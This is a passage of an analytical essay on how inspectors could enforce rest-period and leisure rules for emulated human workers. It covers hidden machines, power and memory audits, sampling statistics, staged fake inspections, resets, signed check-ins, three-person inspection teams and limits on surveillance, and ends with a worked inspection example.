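Clothing factories do something similar when they pass an order to another factory without telling the buyer. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) covers 32,477 orders that a supply-chain company placed with 226 factories in 2013 and 2014. The suppliers sent 36.4 per cent of the orders to factories not on the company's authorised list. Some suppliers did this with every order, some occasionally and some never. An unlisted factory doesn't necessarily treat its workers badly, but the buyer has no way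 to find out. The figure is unusually reliable because suppliers told the company's quality inspectors where each order had gone. They faced no penalty and did not know that anybody was counting. An employer hiding emulated workers would be breaking the law, and so would have a strong reason not to disclose them.

Searching for the hidden machines could be as huge a task as Hanson warned, and the search would have to include slow machines. Running a worker at human speed takes about the same memory as running her at 1,000 times human speed, but only a thousandth of the processing power. A register of computers large enough to hold a worker should therefore go by memory as well as processing power.

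Encryption can hide a worker even on a machine that the inspector has found. Many server chips can already encrypt what is in their memory with little loss of speed. This prevents a data centre's staff from reading a customer's data, and it would also prevent an inspector from seeing whether the program in memory was a weather model or an emulated translator. A stronger method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it typically slows the work down thousands of times or more. Each hour of work by a worker hidden this way would therefore cost thousands of times the normal running cost c. A lawful worker on a 48-hour week costs 3.5c per hour of work, so the method would save money only if it multiplied the computing by less than 3.5.

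Reading the program would not always settle the matter either. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do. Engineers can still analyse many particular programs, but an employer could disguise an emulation as part of a larger job. The law could require the owner of any large computer to account for everything it runs, and treat any computing the owner cannot explain as a violation. Companies with legitimate secrets would object, because inspecting a running machine can expose trade secrets and encryption keys.

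Power meters give the inspector an independent check on the employer's records, because a data centre's electricity use gives a rough total of the subjective hours it could have run, whatever the workers' speeds. Suppose a data centre lists 10,000 workers at speed 1,000, and the inspector can estimate its computing to within 5 per cent. The estimate could miss as many as 500 unlisted workers running at the same speed, who would live through 500,000 subjective years in each clock year. It could miss more if the employer installed more efficient chips and the inspector still used the old figures. The employer could also hide some of its electricity use by generating its own power, although it would still have to get rid of the heat.

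An inspector cannot tell from power use whether emulated workers are working or at leisure. An employer could therefore list imaginary copies as being on permanent holiday and use their share of the electricity to run hidden workers. Random checks requiring proofs of computation would expose this, because the employer could not prove runs that never happened.

An inspector could account for memory more exactly by sending a listed machine enough random data to fill all the memory that its listed workers do not need, then asking for randomly chosen pieces back. If the machine had deleted the data to make room for another worker, it could not return them. She would have to require replies faster than the machine could fetch the data from a disk or another computer. This check can show that a listed machine has no spare room, but it cannot find unlisted machines.

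A register of chips would help with those machines, at least while a few factories make all the hardware capable of running a worker. Each manufacturer could report whom it sold each chip to, and an owner with a missing chip would have to explain where it had gone. The register would be less useful once ordinary household devices could run a worker, or if a country outside the agreement made its own chips.

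The clothing study also suggests looking at prices and output. A supplier who had just sent an order to an unlisted factory was 87 per cent more likely to send the next one to an unlisted factory too. When the price of an order was a quarter below its usual level, the likelihood rose by 9 per cent. A simple model using this information correctly classified more than 82 per cent of orders that had not been used to build it. An inspector could similarly compare the pages a translation company sells with the hours on its list, and visit companies whose prices seem too low for lawful working hours. Unusually high output would be a reason to search but not proof of a violation, because short-lived copies who always work at their peak might explain it. Building such a model would also require known cases of hidden workers, and the clothing study had known cases only because suppliers were willing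 to disclose them.

### How many copies to check

A small random sample is enough to check the copies on the list. Suppose an employer mistreats 1 per cent of its listed copies, and a check always reveals it. The chance that 300 random checks all miss the mistreated copies is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector finds at least one about 95 per cent of the time. The size of the list hardly matters if it is much longer than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well on a billion copies as on 100,000. The inspector needs about 3,000 checks to be equally likely to find mistreatment that affects one copy in 1,000.

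Checks will sometimes miss a case. If they reveal only half of the cases they should, 300 checks have about a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the inspector needs about 600 to get back to 95 per cent.

If the mistreated 1 per cent are not on the list, no number of checks will find one. An employer could also hide only some of them. Suppose an employer runs a million copies and mistreats 10,000, of whom 9,000 are on unlisted machines. About one listed copy in 1,000 is then mistreated, and 300 checks have about a 26 per cent chance of finding one.

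Checking the list more closely could even make the problem worse. Caro and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Plambeck and Taylor in which more auditing can lead a supplier to put effort into hiding violations instead of avoiding them. Once the inspectorate can afford a few hundred good checks of each employer, it should probably spend any further money looking for unlisted machines.

The sampling calculation also assumes that the employer cannot influence or anticipate which workers are chosen. The employer should have to send the inspectorate a fingerprint of its complete list before anybody draws the sample, so that it cannot remove awkward names afterwards. The employer must also get no useful warning. Transparentem recommends unannounced visits to factories, but even one clock minute of warning gives an employer nearly 17 subjective hours to prepare a worker running at speed 1,000.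 Checking hours that are already over and have an outside time stamp would be safer.

### Why "leisure" in a log may not mean free time

A log can be complete and unaltered and still describe an hour wrongly. The machine can measure whether the translator was running and at what speed, but somebody has to decide whether to call the hour work or leisure. *ELD-tampering out-of-service orders* (Dills, 2026) reports that since April 2026, truck inspectors have recorded ordinary false entries, in which a driver enters the wrong duty status, separately from logs falsified by tampering with the device. The technical aids would help an inspector of emulated workers mainly with tampering.

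An employer could label the translator's evening "off duty" while she sat in a virtual garden with her manager, who wanted to discuss tomorrow's chapter. It could also give her a free evening but require her to answer any message within a subjective minute. A proof of computation would confirm that the garden, the manager and the message were all part of a genuine run, but not whether she could have left.

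The approved program could record some of this, including each time a person or message entered her private space, whether she opened work files, and how soon her employer expected a reply. It could reject the label "off duty" for any hour when the manager was present or she was summoned. But the employer could disguise a summons, for example by telling a colleague to ask her a friendly question.

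A fuller record would catch more of these tricks but leave her less free. If the program stored every word she said in the garden, and her employer could read it, she would have spent the evening under observation. The log should therefore record who and what entered or left her private space, but not what happened inside it. The inspectorate should hold the key to that part of the log, because even a list of visitors could show the employer which workers were talking to a union.

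An evening without visitors or messages might still not have been free time. The translator may have spent it working through a difficult paragraph in her head, because copies who returned with a finished draft kept their jobs. The saved states from that evening would contain those thoughts in some form, but engineers who had copied her brain without understanding it could not tell them from a daydream, so an inspector would have to talk to her to find out.

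## Checking with the workers themselves inside a simulated world

Talking to workers is the usual way to check an employer's records. It works best where the employer cannot listen, which is why investigators met garment workers away from their factories. An emulated translator has no such place to go, because her employer's computers simulate her office, her home and her telephone. They could also simulate the inspector she talks to.

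*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) takes its definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. A person is vulnerable to someone else if she needs something to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. The more independent suppliers she has, the less vulnerable she is. A garment worker who wants an honest listener can try a neighbour, a union or a journalist, but the translator can reach them only through her employer. Chomanski also quotes Schwitzgebel and Garza's claim that whoever runs a simulated world has "godlike powers" over the people in it, and can even change their past by returning to a save point.

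An inspector who doubts a human worker's account can look for injuries or a frightened expression. Torture would leave no injuries on an upload, and Hanson thought uploads might have more conscious control over their faces than we do, so their faces might not show the involuntary signs that help people spot a lie. If the employer's software draws an upload's face, the employer could also remove signs of fear from it.

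### Truthful answers that mislead

Suppose an employer has 1,000 copies of the translator. It works 999 of them without rest and gives the last one every evening off, at almost no cost to the company. When an inspector asks to meet a translator, the employer presents a copy of the rested one. She answers every question truthfully and believes that her colleagues live as she does.

The inspector can make this trick harder by interviewing many copies and asking each what she did on her last evening off. If the employer had started 300 copies from one rested translator, they would all describe the same evening. To avoid this, the employer would need 300 translators who had lived separately. It could save their states and present them again the next year, but an inspector who kept notes would recognise the evenings.

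A reset is harder to detect. The employer could make the translator work for a week without a break, restore her to how she was on Sunday night and then let the inspector in. She would sincerely say that she had enjoyed her weekend and was about to start work. The inspector could ask her the date. If she is a week behind, somebody has reset or paused her, and a pause for maintenance may be lawful. The gap is a reason to investigate, but not proof that she worked through the missing week.

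An employer could also use saved states to put the inspectorate's usual questions to copies of the translator from 100 moments in her month, then present her in whichever state gave the best answers. Inspectors would have to vary their questions and keep them secret beforehand.

A translator whom the employer selected for contentment will sincerely say that she is happy with her hours, even without coaching. Her opinion is better evidence of how the employer chose her than of her conditions, so the inspector should ask her about facts, such as when she last stopped working and what would have happened if she had refused a task.

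A complete absence of complaints can be a warning sign. Suppose that in a decent workplace 5 per cent of translators would complain about something if an inspector asked them in private. The chance that 100 independent interviews would produce no complaint is then 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Copies of one person tend to give the same answers, so their silence is less suspicious than that of 100 strangers. An employer who knew about the test could also defeat it by allowing a few minor complaints.

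### Whether the inspector is real

The translator has the opposite problem of not knowing whether an inspector is real. A stranger appears in her virtual office, says he comes from the labour inspectorate and asks whether her employer treats her properly. He might be an inspector, or her manager might have sent him to find out who would complain. A false inspection would fit easily among the staged loyalty tests that Shulman describes.

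Let q be the chance that the inspector interviewing a worker is real. Suppose she would gain G by complaining to a real inspector and lose L by complaining to a false one. She does best to complain only if qG is greater than (1 − q)L. If L is ten times G, q has to be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. An employer who stages nine false inspections for every real one reduces q to 10 per cent, using nine hours of running time per worker. The worker would then keep quiet in the real interview even if nobody was listening in.

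False inspections frighten only workers who remember them or hear about them, so a real inspector can look for them by asking the translator how many inspections she remembers. That is a much safer question for her to answer than whether she has a complaint. If she remembers ten and the inspectorate has made one, her employer probably staged the other nine. To avoid being caught this way, the employer could delete every copy who complained to a false inspector and reset the rest. The remaining copies would not be afraid, but the employer would have got rid of those willing to talk.

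A complaint line raises the same doubt, because the sympathetic voice that answers could be a colleague of her manager's. Parts of her day off may be fake too. If she telephones her sister, the employer could connect her to software trained on her sister's letters. This might satisfy a law against suffering, since she would rest and enjoy the conversation, but it would break the rule on off-duty time, which requires that she be able to reach other people.

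An employer can fake only part of a worker's simulated world. Hanson observed that virtual worlds for relaxation could be anything their users liked, while those for real work would have to reflect the physical, social and software realities that the work concerned. An accountant, for example, must see real invoices with real dates. If her employer tells her that it is still March and she receives an invoice from June, she has a reason to doubt the date she was given. Her evenings contain no such evidence, so the employer can fake leisure more easily than work. A short-lived copy who sees only one document has little chance of noticing a deception.

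The fictional LoadBear's guide for copies who have gained their freedom advises them to memorise the checksum of their library, a short number calculated from all the files, and to recalculate it regularly. If somebody has altered a book, the number should change. A copy who suspects tampering will probably assume that someone is watching and avoid revealing which details troubled him. But he would normally do the calculation on a computer, and whoever controls the computer can make it display the number he expects.

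### Outside contact and shared secrets

The LoadBear licence also contains a draft rule on outside contact. Anyone who runs a copy of LoadBear must give the copy uncensored access to at least one of seven listed bodies, including the governments of Canada and Ontario and a network that the copies set up for themselves. LoadBear says that without this access he has no incentive to cooperate. He also argues that people work harder for a possible share of the proceeds than merely to avoid punishment. The licence is fictional, so it gives no evidence of how employers would behave.

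Naming the bodies in advance is sensible because it stops an employer from inventing a friendly one. But the user needs to provide only one, and would probably choose the least attentive. A statute should let the worker choose and should require access to several. Even then, private contact works only if the employer, whose machines carry the calls, connects them honestly and does not listen, and if the worker still wants to call. In the story, a trafficking ring tries and fails to edit LoadBear so that he cannot report the worst of its business, but a better edit might work.

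Regular check-ins can reveal a problem even when the worker cannot send a message. The copies in the story report on a schedule to their network, which knows of 2,387 who are running and another 182 who missed a check-in and are presumed or confirmed to have been paused or deleted. Fast workers need more frequent check-ins. One copy was running at high speed when his connection failed. He worked alone for 30 subjective years, then tried to break out of his system, and the computer shut him down. The story does not give his speed, but at speed 1,000 those 30 years would last 11 clock days, so a monthly check-in could miss the whole episode. An employer could also cheat by having a contented copy check in for an exhausted one, since the two would sound alike and share every memory from before they separated.

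A secret shared by the worker and a trusted outsider might let each recognise the other. LoadBear agreed such signs with himself before he died, including a "time travel password", but he admits that they are no longer secret because he has published his mind. An employer who holds the translator's saved state could also learn her password, even if nobody can read it directly from the brain model. The employer could start a copy of her, stage a call from the outsider and wait for the copy to say the password.

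An emulated worker could insist that an outsider first identify himself with a password. The employer would then let one genuine call through, record the outsider's side of it, reset her to the moment before the call and play her the recording. She would believe that nobody had used the password yet.

A fresh question would not necessarily protect her from recorded replies. Suppose she thinks of a random number and asks the outsider to return it with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the employer resets her and her surroundings to exactly the same state, she may think of the same number again, and the recorded signature will fit it. Each signed reply therefore has to depend on everything that either person has said so far, so that a recording can be used only to repeat the same conversation word for word.

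The software that checks the signatures still runs on the employer's machines, so this remedy works only if a genuine, untampered chip is running an approved program. The translator could try to check a signature by hand, but her employer's computer simulates the paper she would write on, so it could alter her results. For one common type of signature, the check would also take about 1.5 million single-digit multiplications, or 53 eight-hour days at one multiplication per second.

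### Moving the interview to other machines

If the inspectorate ran the interview on its own computers, the employer could not listen or alter the translator's face. It also could not punish the worker afterwards if she could stay there. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving a digital mind between computers can preserve what matters in survival, and need not be objectionable if the mind consents. The inspectorate could therefore move her with her consent instead of copying her, which avoids creating another person for each interview. The law should let every worker stay, whatever she says, so that staying does not reveal who complained.

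She cannot tell from any of this that the move is genuine. She wakes in an unfamiliar room and somebody assures her that she is safe, but the same would happen in a staged inspection. The inspector should therefore ask about things she has no reason to hide, such as what happened yesterday, before asking whether she wants to complain.

Moving minds also takes time. Hanson assumed in 1994 that running a brain model would take about 10^15 bits of fast memory, or 125 terabytes. At 100 gigabits a second, transferring one worker of that size would take 2.8 hours, and transferring 300 would take 35 days. So the inspectorate would probably have to keep sealed computers in the employer's building and trust that nobody opened them.

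Choosing workers at random prevents the employer from offering its favourites, but the employer could still send a different mind from the one the inspector drew. To guard against this, the employer should have to fingerprint every worker's saved state, as well as its list of names, before the draw. A matching fingerprint proves that the employer did not swap the worker after the draw, though it may have done so before.

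A third party could also keep earlier saved states for comparison. If the translator was logged as off duty at eight on Tuesday evening, and the third party has her state from that moment, an inspector can start it and ask what she is doing. Resetting her later would not erase the memories in that saved state. This check depends on the employer having supplied her true state at the time, without knowing which moments the third party would choose.

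Saving every worker's state every evening would be impractical. A company with 1,000 translators at speed 1,000 completes a million working days in each clock day. Saving one state per working day would take 125 exabytes per clock day at Hanson's figure, unless engineers found a way to store only the changes. The third party would have to save a small random selection.

The archive would also be dangerous, because an inspectorate that stored thousands of skilled workers would be an obvious target for pirates. Hanson warned that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating digital minds can amount to kidnapping and trafficking. The inspectorate could encrypt the stored states and divide the key between a court and the workers' union, so that a thief would need both parts.

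### Who inspects the inspectors

These remedies all transfer trust from the employer to somebody else. Chomanski objects that rule-makers and inspectors are imperfect people just as employers are, and that a single agency with power over emulations could abuse it or be too ignorant to use it well. He cites studies that found that mandatory reporting and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. This weakens Bostrom and Shulman's comparison with child protection, although emulated adults could describe their situation better than small children can.

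Chomanski proposes that emulations hire competing protection agencies and switch if they are dissatisfied. This would avoid one fault of factory audits, because the worker being protected would also be the customer. It assumes that workers have money to spare, and those who earn 10 per cent more than their running costs have very little. They also need to reach a rival agency and know that it is real, which is the problem the agency is supposed to solve. For emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts, he suggests that outsiders could sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same arrangement might suit workers who never complain, though he concedes that it gives potential plaintiffs a financial interest in abuse.

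The joint teams that Shulman proposed for enforcing treaties could also inspect workplaces. A union, an employers' association and the government would each supply one inspector from a lineage it trusts. The three would work inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code anyone can read. As in the treaty version, any one of them could raise the alarm alone, and the hosts would afterwards restore the team to the state saved before the inspection, to protect trade secrets.

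An employer who wanted to suppress a finding would have to corrupt all three inspectors. If the chance of corrupting each were 10 per cent and independent of the others, the chance of corrupting all three would be one in 1,000. The real risk is higher because a fault in the program that houses them would affect all three at once. False accusations are also more likely with three inspectors, since any one of them can raise an alarm. If each raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases, about 3 per cent of innocent employers would be falsely accused.

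Restoring the inspectors also prevents their loyalties from drifting, but it stops them from learning. A company that deceived the team in March would remember what had worked and face the same inexperienced team in June. The inspectorate should publish a list of the tricks it discovers and have the next team read it.

In a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson questions how far such loyalty extends. He argues that successful groups in both nature and business share values closely on a small scale but much less on a large one. He adds that making minds more loyal than people already are would probably make them worse in some other way, such as less mentally agile. The first objection doesn't apply to an inspection team, which is small, but a loyal, slow-witted inspector would be easy to fool. Hanson would rely on property rights and contracts, including rights that protect copies from enslavement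 by other people's copies, but someone would still have to discover when an owner had broken them.

Bostrom and Shulman later described a simpler version, in which a single digital inspector has full access to a private computer, reports whether a crime is taking place and can then discard its memories. If the inspector's source code is public, anyone can check how it works. They argue that this could protect legitimate secrets, since only the report is released.

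This protects the company's secrets better than the translator's privacy. The inspector would still have watched her quarrel with her sister, even if it forgot the quarrel a minute later. In the troubleshooting section of the fictional LoadBear licence, a user who complains about LoadBear's free-time activities is asked to imagine living under somebody who could watch his every action and end him at will. He would feel the strain of monitoring himself in every waking moment. Enforcing a leisure standard this way would damage the leisure it was meant to protect, so inspectors should normally interview workers who agree to talk and not watch anyone's free time.

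The larger danger is the permanent totalitarianism that Shulman warned of. His treaty teams would "observe and test every member of the global citizenry". Bostrom and Shulman list worker safety alongside drug prohibitions and gambling laws among the laws that might reach inside computers. Restoring an inspector's memory protects people against leaks, but it would not stop a government from switching inspectors from checking rest periods to looking for political meetings simply by changing their instructions.

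Public source code would make such a change visible, which would help if people were still free to object. A limit on the inspectorate's computing would help more. Watching every worker with her own inspector would roughly double the computing that a society spends on workers, while checking one hour in 10,000 would add about a hundredth of a per cent. A legislature could cap inspection at a tenth of a per cent of the computing spent on workers, which would be ample for checking a labour standard but far too little to watch everybody. I think sampling rest periods within such a cap is worth the loss of privacy, but observing them continuously is not.

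### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose an inspectorate arrives on a Wednesday morning at a company that lists 1,000 emulated translators, all running at human speed. They are easier to inspect than a fast workforce, because a minute's warning gives them only a minute to prepare. An approved program on the company's machines saves the states of 100 translators at random moments each day and stores them on the inspectorate's sealed disks. Each row of the table gives a step of the inspection and what the inspector has to take on trust from the company.

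| Step | What the inspector must trust the company about |
|---|---|
| The company sends a list of its translators and a fingerprint of each one's current state | That the list names every translator it runs |
| The inspectorate draws 300 names at random | Nothing, if it generates the random numbers itself |
| The company moves those 300, with their consent, to the inspectorate's sealed computers | That they are the people who do the work, that they were free to refuse, and that nobody has opened the computers |
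| A team of three interviews each translator for an hour about the previous week | That nobody reset, edited or selected her before the company sent the fingerprints |
| The team starts the 100 states saved on Tuesday, asks each what she is doing and compares the answer with the log | That the program saved the translators who were working, and the company did not learn the chosen moments |
| The team asks customers how many pages they bought and compares this with the listed hours | That the company has named all its customers |
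| The team publishes its finding, and the hosts restore it to its saved state | That the company will not punish the translators who stayed behind |

Of the 300 translators, 299 describe ordinary evenings that differ from one another. The other believes it is Tuesday morning. The company says that a machine failed overnight and that it restored her from a backup, which is plausible and may be lawful. The log shows that she was off duty from six o'clock on Tuesday, which she does not remember.

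One of the 100 saved states is hers, from 7:40 that evening. The team starts it and finds her at her desk, halfway through a chapter that her manager wants by midnight. The log is false, and the company can no longer use the machine failure to explain why nobody remembers the evening. Without the saved state, the inspector would have known only that she was missing a day and that the company had an explanation for it. The team was lucky, since the program saved only one translator in ten on Tuesday. If the company had done this to 30 of the 1,000 translators, the program would have been much more likely to save at least one of them, but the saved state would have helped only if it came from the four or five hours in question.

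The inspectorate now has two translators to look after. The one from Tuesday evening is a new person with a chapter to finish and no job to return to, and the other 99 the team started are in the same position. The company must pay for their running time, or the inspection will have broken the rules it was meant to enforce. The translator from Wednesday has learned from a stranger, in a room she has never seen, that her employer took a day from her. The inspector can let her talk to her Tuesday self, who remembers that day. She may well believe what she hears, but an employer testing her loyalty could have arranged the same meeting.
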